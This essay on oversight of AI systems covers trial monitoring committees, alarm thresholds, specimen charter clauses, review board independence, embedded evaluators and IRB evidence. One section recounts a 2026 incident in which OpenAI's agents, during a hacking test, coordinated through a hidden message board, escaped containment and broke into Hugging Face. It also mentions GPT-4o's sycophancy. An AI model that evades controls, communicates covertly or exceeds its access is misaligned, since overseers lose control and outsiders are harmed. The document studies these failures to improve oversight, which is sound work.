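Medical researchers have long had to decide when accumulating bad results justify stopping a trial. A large trial may run for years, and if the drug is killing patients, someone has to notice before the trial ends. The doctors treating them usually can't, because they don't know which patients are getting the drug.

Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent doctors and at least one statistician. The committee can compare results between patients on the drug and those in the other group while the trial is running. Its charter, which it normally adopts before seeing any results, sets out its membership, conflicts of interest, meeting dates, the reports it receives and the statistical rule for recommending a stop.

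The committee usually only advises the trial's sponsor, normally a drug company or a public research agency, which may reject its recommendation. Rejecting a safety recommendation would be a large risk for the sponsor, since regulators and hospital ethics boards can also stop a trial. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib found 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping, and Pfizer promptly ended the trial and the drug's development.

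Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the drug has no effect and the committee applies this test five times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5% at the first test to about 8% by the second, 11% by the third, 13% by the fourth and 14% by the fifth. If the five tests used entirely separate data, the chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is lower in a trial because each test includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

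The Haybittle-Peto rule corrects this by making early stops much harder. At each interim look, the committee recommends stopping only if chance would produce a difference that large less than 0.1% of the time. The final analysis keeps the usual 5% threshold. With four interim looks, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5.4% (4 × 0.1% + 5%).

### A monthly check of a deployed system

The same reasoning produces the alarm levels for the shop's agent. Suppose the review board accepted a rate of one unauthorised purchase per 1,000 conversations. The agent has about 30,000 conversations a month, and staff check a random 10,000 of them. At the accepted rate, staff will find an average of ten unauthorised purchases a month, but by chance they will find 16 or more in about 5% of months and 22 or more in 0.07%.

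| | Alarm at 16 | Alarm at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in one month | 4.9% | 0.07% |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 45% | 0.8% |
| Chance of catching a doubled error rate in the first month | 84% | 36% |

If the shop suspended the agent whenever staff found 16 errors, it would have a 45% chance of suspending it needlessly within a year. If it always waited for 22 errors, it would probably miss a doubling of the error rate in the first month and would have a 27% chance of still missing it after three months.

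A trial's committee has to accept a trade-off like this because stopping is nearly the only action it can take, and a trial stopped because of a chance result may never restart. The shop can also investigate, which might occupy two people for a few days. It can investigate at 16 and suspend the agent at 22 or after two consecutive months of 16 or more. This rule has roughly a 3% chance of causing a needless suspension in a year. It would catch a doubled error rate within two months 82% of the time, compared with 59% for suspending only at 22.

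Most deployed systems also lack the randomly chosen comparison group that a trial has. If unauthorised purchases rise in December, the agent may have become worse, or hurried customers may be giving vaguer instructions. The shop could keep a random 5% of the customers concerned on its old service and compare the two groups, but it would have to justify giving some customers what it believes is worse service.

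Developers may update an AI agent every week, whereas a drug stays the same during a trial. A monthly average can hide a bad version that was live for three days, so staff should record which version handled each conversation. Unlike a trial, monitoring continues for as long as the product does, so even an alarm with a strict threshold will eventually go off by chance.

A trial committee mostly monitors outcomes that researchers chose in advance, but an AI system can fail in ways nobody thought to measure, as GPT-4o did when it became sycophantic. Monitoring therefore also needs a person who reads complaints and unusual conversations. Some events should lead to suspension without a statistical test. If the agent empties one customer's bank account, the shop should stop it that day and work out the error rate later.

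### OpenAI and Hugging Face, summer 2026

The Hugging Face incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that describes several of the company's own mistakes. OpenAI was running the agents on a test of hacking skill in an isolated environment, and they went looking for the answers outside it.

| Date in 2026 | Events | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left messages for one another and got onto the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
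| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | The company found that someone had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | The company did not notice |
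| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | |
| 19–20 July | Another alert exposed the agents' activity | The company began stopping the tests, linked them to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Public disclosure |

The on-call staff in June apparently needed a reason to stop the test and didn't think they had one. OpenAI has since reversed that default and now expects responders to pause any activity that triggers a severe monitoring alert, unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the June test would probably have stopped, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real and traced it to agents using an internal service as an improvised message board.

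One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about it or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the crash as a break-in to repair. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but the agents created another within days. If every alert had gone into a single register, the leaders could have found the earlier ones before letting the tests resume.

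The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Not For Private Gain goes further and calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. Hindsight is a fair excuse for May, when one strange message among a great many training runs might have seemed harmless, but a weaker one for 7 July. By then responders knew that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal server, and that agents in a hacking test had been using it to move around the network. That was reason enough to keep the tests off for another week, whether or not responders could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

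It is also unclear who approved the restart. OpenAI now plans to clarify who decides on pausing activity, imposing containment and "approving restoration", which suggests that these responsibilities were not clear enough in July.

#### The committee's part

No public record shows when the Safety and Security Committee was told about the agents' activity. In its 21 July disclosure, later updated, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and that the company was "regularly briefing" members on the new controls. The August technical report adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance. These statements all concern the response to the attack. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish what the committee knew about the earlier escapes and its part in the decisions that followed them.

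The group wants stricter control of OpenAI, and it interprets the gaps accordingly. The committee may have known by 5 July and agreed with the restart, but that would raise a different question about its judgement. OpenAI could settle when the committee knew by publishing a date.

The independent investigation doesn't fill the gap. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out the signs in May, the advice in June and most of the discussion that must have preceded the restart. A charter should let the review board, not the managers whose decisions are in question, set the scope of an outside investigation.

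*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. Under the specimen escalation clause, the review board could have turned such a warning into a dispute with a deadline.

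OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but engineers studying the incident also used it to improve their monitoring methods, and a known attack is easier to catch in retrospect than a new one. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it announced in August.

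Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that Anthropic and Meta have also reported their models breaking into real systems during tests. Whether SB 53 required a report is debatable. Nobody was physically hurt. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived the company and whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit" such behaviour.

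### Who may suspend a live system

A vote of the review board takes too long in an emergency. The shop should let any one of the engineer on call, the owner of the monitoring plan, and the chair of the review board stop the agent immediately, without a manager's consent. Restarting it should require approval from whoever approved the release. Otherwise the product manager could reverse the engineer's decision an hour later.

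Some of these suspensions will be mistakes. If the hiring software earns $20,000 a working day, a mistaken two-day suspension costs $40,000, far less than the $100 million that a wrongful release might cost. The review board can limit the loss by meeting within two working days to confirm or end the suspension. The company should not penalise an employee for an honest mistake, or the next engineer on call will wait for certainty before suspending the software.

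Governments may acquire similar powers. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes three proposals from California and Congress for handling AI emergencies, none of which had become law by 23 November 2026. It objects that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without settling what evidence is enough, who acts on it, or whether anyone has tested the procedure. The same objection applies to a charter that lets an ethics board suspend a system.

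Suddenly withdrawing a system can hurt its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice. Some users had built their work around the older model or become attached to it, and their protests led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. The removal was a product decision, but a safety suspension would have surprised the same users just as much.

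The harm can also be physical. Suppose a hospital tool warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and prevents 30 bad prescriptions a week. Staff discover that it wrongly marks one new drug as safe, which causes one bad prescription a week. Switching off the whole tool would prevent that one but allow the 30 it now prevents. It would be much better to block the tool's answers about the new drug, tell every doctor why, and leave the rest running.

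The charter should therefore include measures short of shutting the system down. Developers can close the system to new users, remove one function, require human approval of each action, or return to an earlier version. The last option works only if engineers have kept that version ready to run. For each system that people depend on, the developers should also prepare a substitute, such as extra staff to read job applications, and a message explaining what has happened. If a fault is spreading or could kill someone, and no partial measure reliably contains it, the person on call should shut the system down and deal with the disruption afterwards.

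### A specimen monitoring clause

This clause applies to Tier 2 and Tier 3 systems and works with the earlier specimen clauses. Schedule E would list the company's legal reporting deadlines and the official who receives each report.

> Every approval must name the measures that staff will monitor, an alarm level for investigation and another for suspension, an owner who is not responsible for the product's sales, due dates for monitoring reports, and an expiry date no more than 12 months away. The review board must set the alarm levels before release. Only the review board may relax them, and not while an alarm is under investigation. Before release and every quarter afterwards, developers must rehearse withdrawing the system in front of the review board's staff and record how long it takes. The owner must send each report to the developers and the review board's staff at the same time. A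 re-review is compulsory if a measure reaches either alarm level; a report is more than five working days late; the system causes serious harm or narrowly avoids it; a safeguard fails; new evidence contradicts the evidence file; or a similar system fails elsewhere in a way that this one might. The owner, the engineer on call and the chair of the review board may each suspend a system at once, in whole or in part, without anyone's consent. They must suspend it if a measure reaches the suspension level, or if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. They should choose the narrowest suspension that reliably contains the danger, and developers must immediately switch to the substitute service and tell users. The review board must confirm, narrow or end the suspension within two working days. If it misses this deadline, the suspension continues and the case passes to the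 committee named in Schedule C. Only the body that approved the release may approve a restart, after it has seen every earlier alert about the system. These rules also apply to tests that need a containment plan. Any breach of containment ends approval of the plan, and staff must report the breach to the review board and the committee named in Schedule C within 24 hours. Anyone who suspects a serious incident must tell the company's lawyers within four hours, on any day of the week. The lawyers must report it within the calendar deadlines in Schedule E. Before repairing the system, developers must preserve an exact copy of it and its logs. The review board sets the scope of any outside investigation. If developers apply for renewal at least 30 working days before an approval expires and the review board has not decided in time, the approval continues for up to 20 working days, unless the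 system is suspended.

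## Appointment, access to information and staff

A review board with a veto can still let almost everything through if its members learn too little to object. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The people who know most tend to hold real authority, even when a charter gives formal authority to the board.

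Their model has a boss and a subordinate who choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. If the boss's investigation succeeds, she picks the project that suits her best. If only the subordinate's succeeds, he recommends the one that suits him best, and she accepts it. She could overrule him, but his choice is usually tolerable for her, and choosing blindly might land her with a disaster. Before the cost of investigating, her expected result as a share of the best possible one is:

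*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*

Here *E* is the chance that she finds out for herself, *e* is the chance that he finds out, and *α* is the share of her best result that she gets from his favourite project.

### A veto with little information

The same formula, with its variables redefined, gives the share of serious hazards that a review board learns about. *E* is now the chance that the board's staff find a hazard on their own, *e* is the chance that the developers know of it, and *α* is the chance that developers who know of it will disclose it.

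Suppose 20 dangerous systems a year reach the board, as might happen at the company with 400 launches. Suppose also that the staff find 10% of the hazards themselves, and that the developers know of 80% and disclose half of those.

| | Board finds | Developers disclose | Board never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Better staff, who find 40% | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Developers disclose all they know | 2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
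| Both | 8 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

A stronger veto would not change any of these figures. In this example, full disclosure helps more than better staff, but no rule will achieve it. A board without staff also could not tell how much information it was missing.

Better staff may also discourage the subordinate from investigating. In the model, the subordinate investigates less when the boss is likely to be informed, because the boss will then decide anyway. With the simplest effort-cost function, raising *E* from 10% to 40% would cut *e* from 80% to 53%. The board would still learn of more hazards than before, 11.2 instead of 9.2.

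Disclosure is harder to secure. According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the boss's does better to keep the boss uninformed, while a subordinate the boss cannot overrule always gains from informing her. This supports the argument by Axon's former board members that developers talk more freely to a board that only advises. But Aghion and Tirole's model concerns initiative, where nobody knows the right project in advance. They note that closer checking does improve behaviour where everyone knows what counts as misconduct. A charter can make it clear that hiding a failed test is misconduct by naming it as a breach.

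An uninformed boss can also refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out a disaster. The specimen evidence clause does this by putting the burden of proof on developers. This approach works only if someone on the board's side can check the evidence.

### Appointment, terms and pay

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so a member who objects to a launch may need the chief executive's approval to stay on the next year. Even if nobody is dropped for objecting, an executive is likely to choose people whose judgement he already finds reasonable.

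In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. They also think an oversight body should control its own membership, and criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees.

Staggered terms protect a board against sudden replacement. If seven members serve three-year terms and no more than three terms end in any year, a company that wants to replace four members has to wait for two rounds of appointments, at least a year apart. Most disputes about a launch end sooner than that. With one-year terms, the company could replace all seven members within a year.

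A review board that picks its own successors may end up with members who agree with one another. If the review board nominates candidates and a committee of directors appoints them, each has a check on the other.

Pay can bias even a carefully chosen board member. A member with $500,000 in company shares loses $25,000 if blocking a launch lowers the share price by 5%. Outside members should therefore get a fixed fee and no shares. Employees on the board will often own shares anyway, which is a good reason to require at least one outside member's vote for approval.

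### Documents, people and money

The board's staff should have standing read access to the systems where developers record tests and incidents, because board members can request only the documents they know exist.

Board members also need to talk in private to the people who ran the tests, because an engineer whose manager is present may play down a worrying result. But a right to question staff is less useful when they are afraid to answer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in October 2026, after the company had dismissed them from its safety and alignment work. They said that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that employees no longer knew which contacts with outside experts were allowed. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is one side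 of a dispute, but a committee that relies on candid staff would want to find out whether the fear is real.

The board needs its own lawyer for disputes with management, because the company's lawyers normally take instructions from management. It also needs a budget it can spend without a manager's approval, especially on outside testers. Otherwise the head of product can block an unwelcome test by refusing to pay for it.

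Wide access to company information creates risks. Everyone who can open an unreleased model could leak it, and sharing legal advice may weaken the company's right to keep it confidential in court. A secure room for viewing sensitive material and a short list of exceptions to access address most of these risks, provided that developers don't decide what the exceptions cover.

### OpenAI's foundation

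OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has strong formal authority, but its real authority is less certain. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. Those nine could outvote the other two on a proposal to narrow the committee's powers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

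OpenAI's two foundation-only directors are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano. The company's agreements with the attorneys general required it to have a second such director by late October 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom it added in July, did not meet this requirement because they joined both boards. It appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline.

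Christiano also sits on the committee and, like Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings without voting, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. Observers hear what the directors hear, so their access is useful only if management keeps the directors informed. OpenAI's directors were not told at their meeting about the GPT-4 test in India.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he should know what to ask for. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The foundation notes that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The recusal presumably applies to his government job, since it would otherwise prevent him from doing most of the committee's work.

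Business ties are harder to separate from the directors' work. *Not For Private Gain* points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, large enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer wants reliable models but may also want them soon. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but does not remove it.

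The committee's lack of visible staff may matter more than the overlap. The company must give the foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, under an agreement that is not public. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 29 working weeks to read at one minute each.

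Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". His answer suggests that he expects safety work to happen in the company, but the question was about staff for safety research, so he did not rule out analysts who support the committee. If the company also lends staff to the committee, those employees' careers depend on the managers whose work they check. The agreement with California lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and a charter could give a review board the same right at the company's expense.

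OpenAI must issue a public report on its mission at least once a year, and it could answer many of these questions there. It had published none by September 2026. The first was due around the end of October, and it is unclear whether the company had published it by early December.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against relying on a test shortly before release, because internal use carries dangers, models can recognise tests, and much of the risk lies in the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors are running.

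On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessors | What they may see | What they may publish | What the company may hold back |
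|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within set limits, for four months | Its own reports, and an account of the limits on its work | Confidential information; OpenAI may also ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, for six weeks | Its own findings | The same |
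| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings | The same |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most ambitious of the OpenAI projects. Six researchers will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, judging how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

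Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that the narrower version might not show whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

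Apollo could make that complaint publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions of its work. Every outside tester should have this right. Without it, readers may take "we found no subversion" to mean that the testers looked everywhere. Letting a company redact anything "confidential" is also risky, since it can apply that label to almost any embarrassing fact. A review board should receive the full report, even if the public version leaves things out.

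The evaluators' independence is in dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, not have other significant business with them, and not make payment depend on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many of the forum's 12 member organisations grew with funding from the effective altruism movement and share personnel with one another and with the industry. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce.

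Shared funders may reduce the benefit of hiring several evaluators, even though they do not give OpenAI control over anyone's findings. Two teams that each miss 30% of hazards for unrelated reasons together miss 9%, but they could together miss the full 30% if they were trained to look in the same places. A board that hires two evaluators should pick ones with different methods and funders, and include people who study ordinary harms such as discrimination.

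### What Meta's Oversight Board can teach

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board, which issues binding rulings on posts, have offered AI companies lessons from their experience. Yoshino and Lemos give the most specific list. They want fixed terms, irrevocable funding, members from around the world, published reasons, and a public reply from the company to every decision and recommendation. They also want standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, and suggest international human rights law as one source. Suzanne Nossel uses the same experience to assess what AI oversight would need in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026). The full board addressed AI developers on 1 October in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

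Meta's Oversight Board is funded through an irrevocable trust, but it still depends on Meta to add money. Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to last through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, stressed that the money would go into the trust. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta cut the funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for the next two years and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, and that staff were expecting layoffs.

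These accounts are compatible, and the members' advice is sound. Meta's past payments are irrevocable, so it cannot punish a single ruling by taking the money back. But it can decline to pay more, and everyone on the board knows when the money runs out.

An endowment would solve the problem but would be expensive. To spend $30 million a year from a 4% return, the board would need $750 million, nearly six times Meta's initial contribution. A company's review board costs far less to run, and it may be enough to require the company to always keep two years of the board's budget in a separate account. An executive angry about a blocked launch then could not cut off the board's funding before the dispute is over.

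### A specimen access clause

This clause works with the earlier specimen clauses. Approval of a Tier 3 system takes four votes and only three members may be insiders, so at least one outsider must agree. Schedule F would set the minimum budget and number of staff.

> At least four of the review board's seven members must be outsiders who have never worked for the company and have no other business with it. The committee named in Schedule C appoints members from the review board's nominees, and the chief executive takes no part. Members serve a single three-year term, and no more than three terms may end in the same year. The committee must fill a vacancy within 30 days. Only the full board of directors may remove a member, and only for serious misconduct, an undeclared conflict of interest or prolonged absence, after giving written reasons and hearing the member. A member's vote is never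 a ground for removal. The company must pay outside members a fixed fee and give them no shares. No member's pay or promotion may depend on a release. Members must declare their interests every quarter and may not vote on a system in which they have a personal stake. The review board hires, directs and dismisses its own staff and chooses its own lawyer. The company must keep at least two years of the budget in Schedule F in an account that only the review board can spend from. The review board's staff may read all test results, logs and incident reports, and may test any version of a system, without asking the developers. The company must supply any other document within two working days. Only its chief lawyer may refuse, in writing, and only if the law forbids disclosure or the document contains confidential legal advice. The release stays on hold until the review board receives the document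 or the committee named in Schedule C upholds the refusal. If the committee upholds the refusal, the review board may treat the missing document as evidence against release. The review board and its staff may question any employee or contractor in private. Knowingly hiding, altering or delaying evidence is a serious breach of this charter. The review board may hire outside testers, whose pay must not depend on their findings, and the company must give them the same access as employees doing the same work. Testers may publish their findings and describe any access the company refused. The company may redact only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It must mark each redaction, may not alter a conclusion, and may not delay publication by more than 30 days. The review board must receive every report in full.

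## Measured effects of review on what gets built

A review board with a veto, good information and its own staff should change what a company releases. Companies publish little that shows whether it does, so the most detailed evidence comes from universities and hospitals.

### Research money that waits for review

At Stanford University, researchers who applied to a major AI funding programme had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, philosophy and medicine then read the proposals the programme wanted to fund, and the programme released no money until the panel had finished. The panel could recommend refusal, but the programme made the final decision.

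Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report the results of the first year.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large grants and 35 small ones) |
| Sent back to the researchers for a response | All 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones |
| Refused | None |
| Small projects where the panel raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned | 26 of 35 |
| Survey respondents who said the process had influenced their project's design | 58% overall, 67% of those whose proposals the panel sent back |

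One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether the tutors would learn to focus on pupils who were unlikely to drop out anyway. The researchers promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present and to test the tutors on diverse groups of pupils.

The 58% figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from researchers on only 23 of the 35 small projects, and the survey left out the large grants. If the process influenced none of the 12 projects that did not respond, the share falls to about 38%. Projects counted as "influenced" may also have changed very little. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, six expected to make one, five reported no change, and one said the panel's advice concerned data the team had already collected.

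Bernstein and colleagues note that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few of them had applied because of the ethics review. Those researchers may be easier to influence than a product team with a deadline. The interviews also ended within months of the review, too early to show whether researchers kept their promises.

### Promises after the reviewers lose their power

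Another study gives reason to doubt that such promises last. Reviewers for ICLR, a large AI research conference, can flag a paper on ethical grounds. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for later public versions of flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 such versions and compared each with the original.

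In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed how they described the work, for example by adding a paragraph on possible harms. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing personal identifiers or adding safety tests. The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

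Conference reviewers have less power than a review board with a veto. They see the work when it is nearly finished, and authors can submit a rejected paper to another conference, where reviewers may not know it was flagged. Developers inside a company usually can't take a rejected system to another board, so the 17% may understate what a veto would achieve. But a board that approves a system on conditions and never checks whether they are met also loses its power over the developers. The study leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made real changes to get in.

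### Institutional review boards

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have much firmer authority. In the United States, an IRB must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins, and can reject it. Under US rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which is one reason Stanford set up a separate panel for AI.

When many hospitals join one study, each hospital's IRB often reviews the same protocol (the written plan for the research), so researchers can see how far IRBs disagree about identical facts. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes how IRBs reviewed the protocol for a study of quality improvement at 14 sites. Twelve IRBs gave it an expedited review, while two discussed it at a full meeting. Eleven required documented consent from participants and three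 did not.

A larger comparison, *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, covers PARITY, an international clinical study in poorer countries. Of 60 IRBs, 44 would let researchers proceed without individual consent and 16 would not. Two of these IRBs picked at random would disagree 40% of the time, compared with 50% if each had decided by coin toss. Some of the disagreement may be justified, since the IRBs work under different national laws.

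Differences in review requirements may also have affected which hospitals took part. Among hospitals that joined PARITY, 82% had an IRB that would waive consent, compared with 47% of those that did not join. Hospitals that did not join were also about twice as likely to require a legal review. Strict requirements may have discouraged them from joining, but hospitals with few research staff might have both stricter procedures and less time for an international study.

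IRBs can disagree even about what kind of study they are reviewing. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes the approval of a brain-injury study in 18 countries. Fourteen countries classed it as observational, meaning that researchers would only record what happened to patients. France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and the Netherlands and Serbia chose mixed categories. A company's staff could also disagree about an AI system's tier, so it makes sense to record earlier classifications and use them as precedents.

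Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit Patel and colleagues' study to the IRBs, which then took an average of 14 days to approve it. The IRBs therefore accounted for less than a quarter of the combined time. A company that blames its review board for slow launches should check how long developers take to complete the evidence file. However, *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* warns that a full review at every site can cause significant delays and ethically unjustified differences in how sites treat patients.

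These studies measure disagreement and delay, not harm prevented, which is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if a study that an IRB refused or changed had gone ahead as proposed. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, write that IRBs have been proven to make research safer for its subjects, but only as background and without a figure. Inconsistent IRBs could still prevent a great deal of harm. For example, two IRBs might disagree about a consent form but both stop a trial of a dangerous drug.

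### Hospital committees that approve AI

Hospital committees are a closer comparison, because they decide whether a particular AI system goes into use. Stanford Health Care's data science team puts proposed systems through a FURM assessment (for "fair, useful and reliable AI models"). The team interviews developers, clinicians and patient representatives about ethical problems, simulates how useful the system would be, and estimates its cost. An executive committee then recommends which systems should advance. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six cases.

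| Proposed use of AI | Patients a year | An ethical concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease | 1,400 | Meant to help patients whom doctors often miss, such as non-white patients, but most of those screened would be white | Advanced |
| Improving records and billing codes | 35,000 | Patients' bills could rise | Advanced |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from scans | 5,800 | Unclear who would act on the results | Did not advance |
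| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Could favour patients who already seek more care | Did not advance; nurses would cost too much for so few patients |
| Detecting a severe type of heart attack | 150 | Other patients might have less access to heart tests | Did not advance; too few patients |
| Identifying sepsis caught in hospital | 2,700 | Nobody had tested the model in a clinic | Did not advance; needed outside funding |

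Four of the six systems did not advance, but Callahan and colleagues attribute three of those decisions to cost and patient numbers, not ethics. Both systems that advanced had also raised ethical concerns. The executives tended to favour projects whose ethical problems staff could monitor or fix by changing how clinicians used the system. The ethical review may therefore have improved the two systems that advanced without stopping any of the six, though six cases described by the team that assessed them are thin evidence.

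Callahan and colleagues wrote that every proposed system needed an assessment. *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a narrower rule that exempts tools such as meeting transcription. It also reports that a governance group that includes executives makes the final decision on whether to deploy a system.

Duke University's hospitals require staff to register every algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. A registered model must pass several checkpoints, where the oversight programme can stop it. The programme covered 52 models when Duke's researchers described it, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. Wicklund, an editor at HealthLeaders, reports that Duke now uses more than 80 AI tools. These figures show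 that the programme has a substantial workload, but not how many models it changed or stopped.

In 2023, Hadley and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked with AI, eight of whom described a working review board, mostly in health or finance. Five of the eight boards could make decisions. Four of the eight had no stated measure of success. The others tracked measures such as the number of approvals, problems caught before release, or findings that developers were late to resolve. One relied on the absence of public failures, which is a poor measure because a company can avoid a scandal for years by luck.

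### How many companies have a board that can stop a release

Estimates of how many companies have an AI review body vary widely because researchers count different things. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) draws on public disclosures by 2,972 companies around the world. About 40% reported that their board of directors or a committee oversees AI, but only 3.8% reported an AI ethics committee. The report does not make clear whether the 3.8% is a share of all the companies (about 113) or of those with dedicated AI governance staff (about 35).

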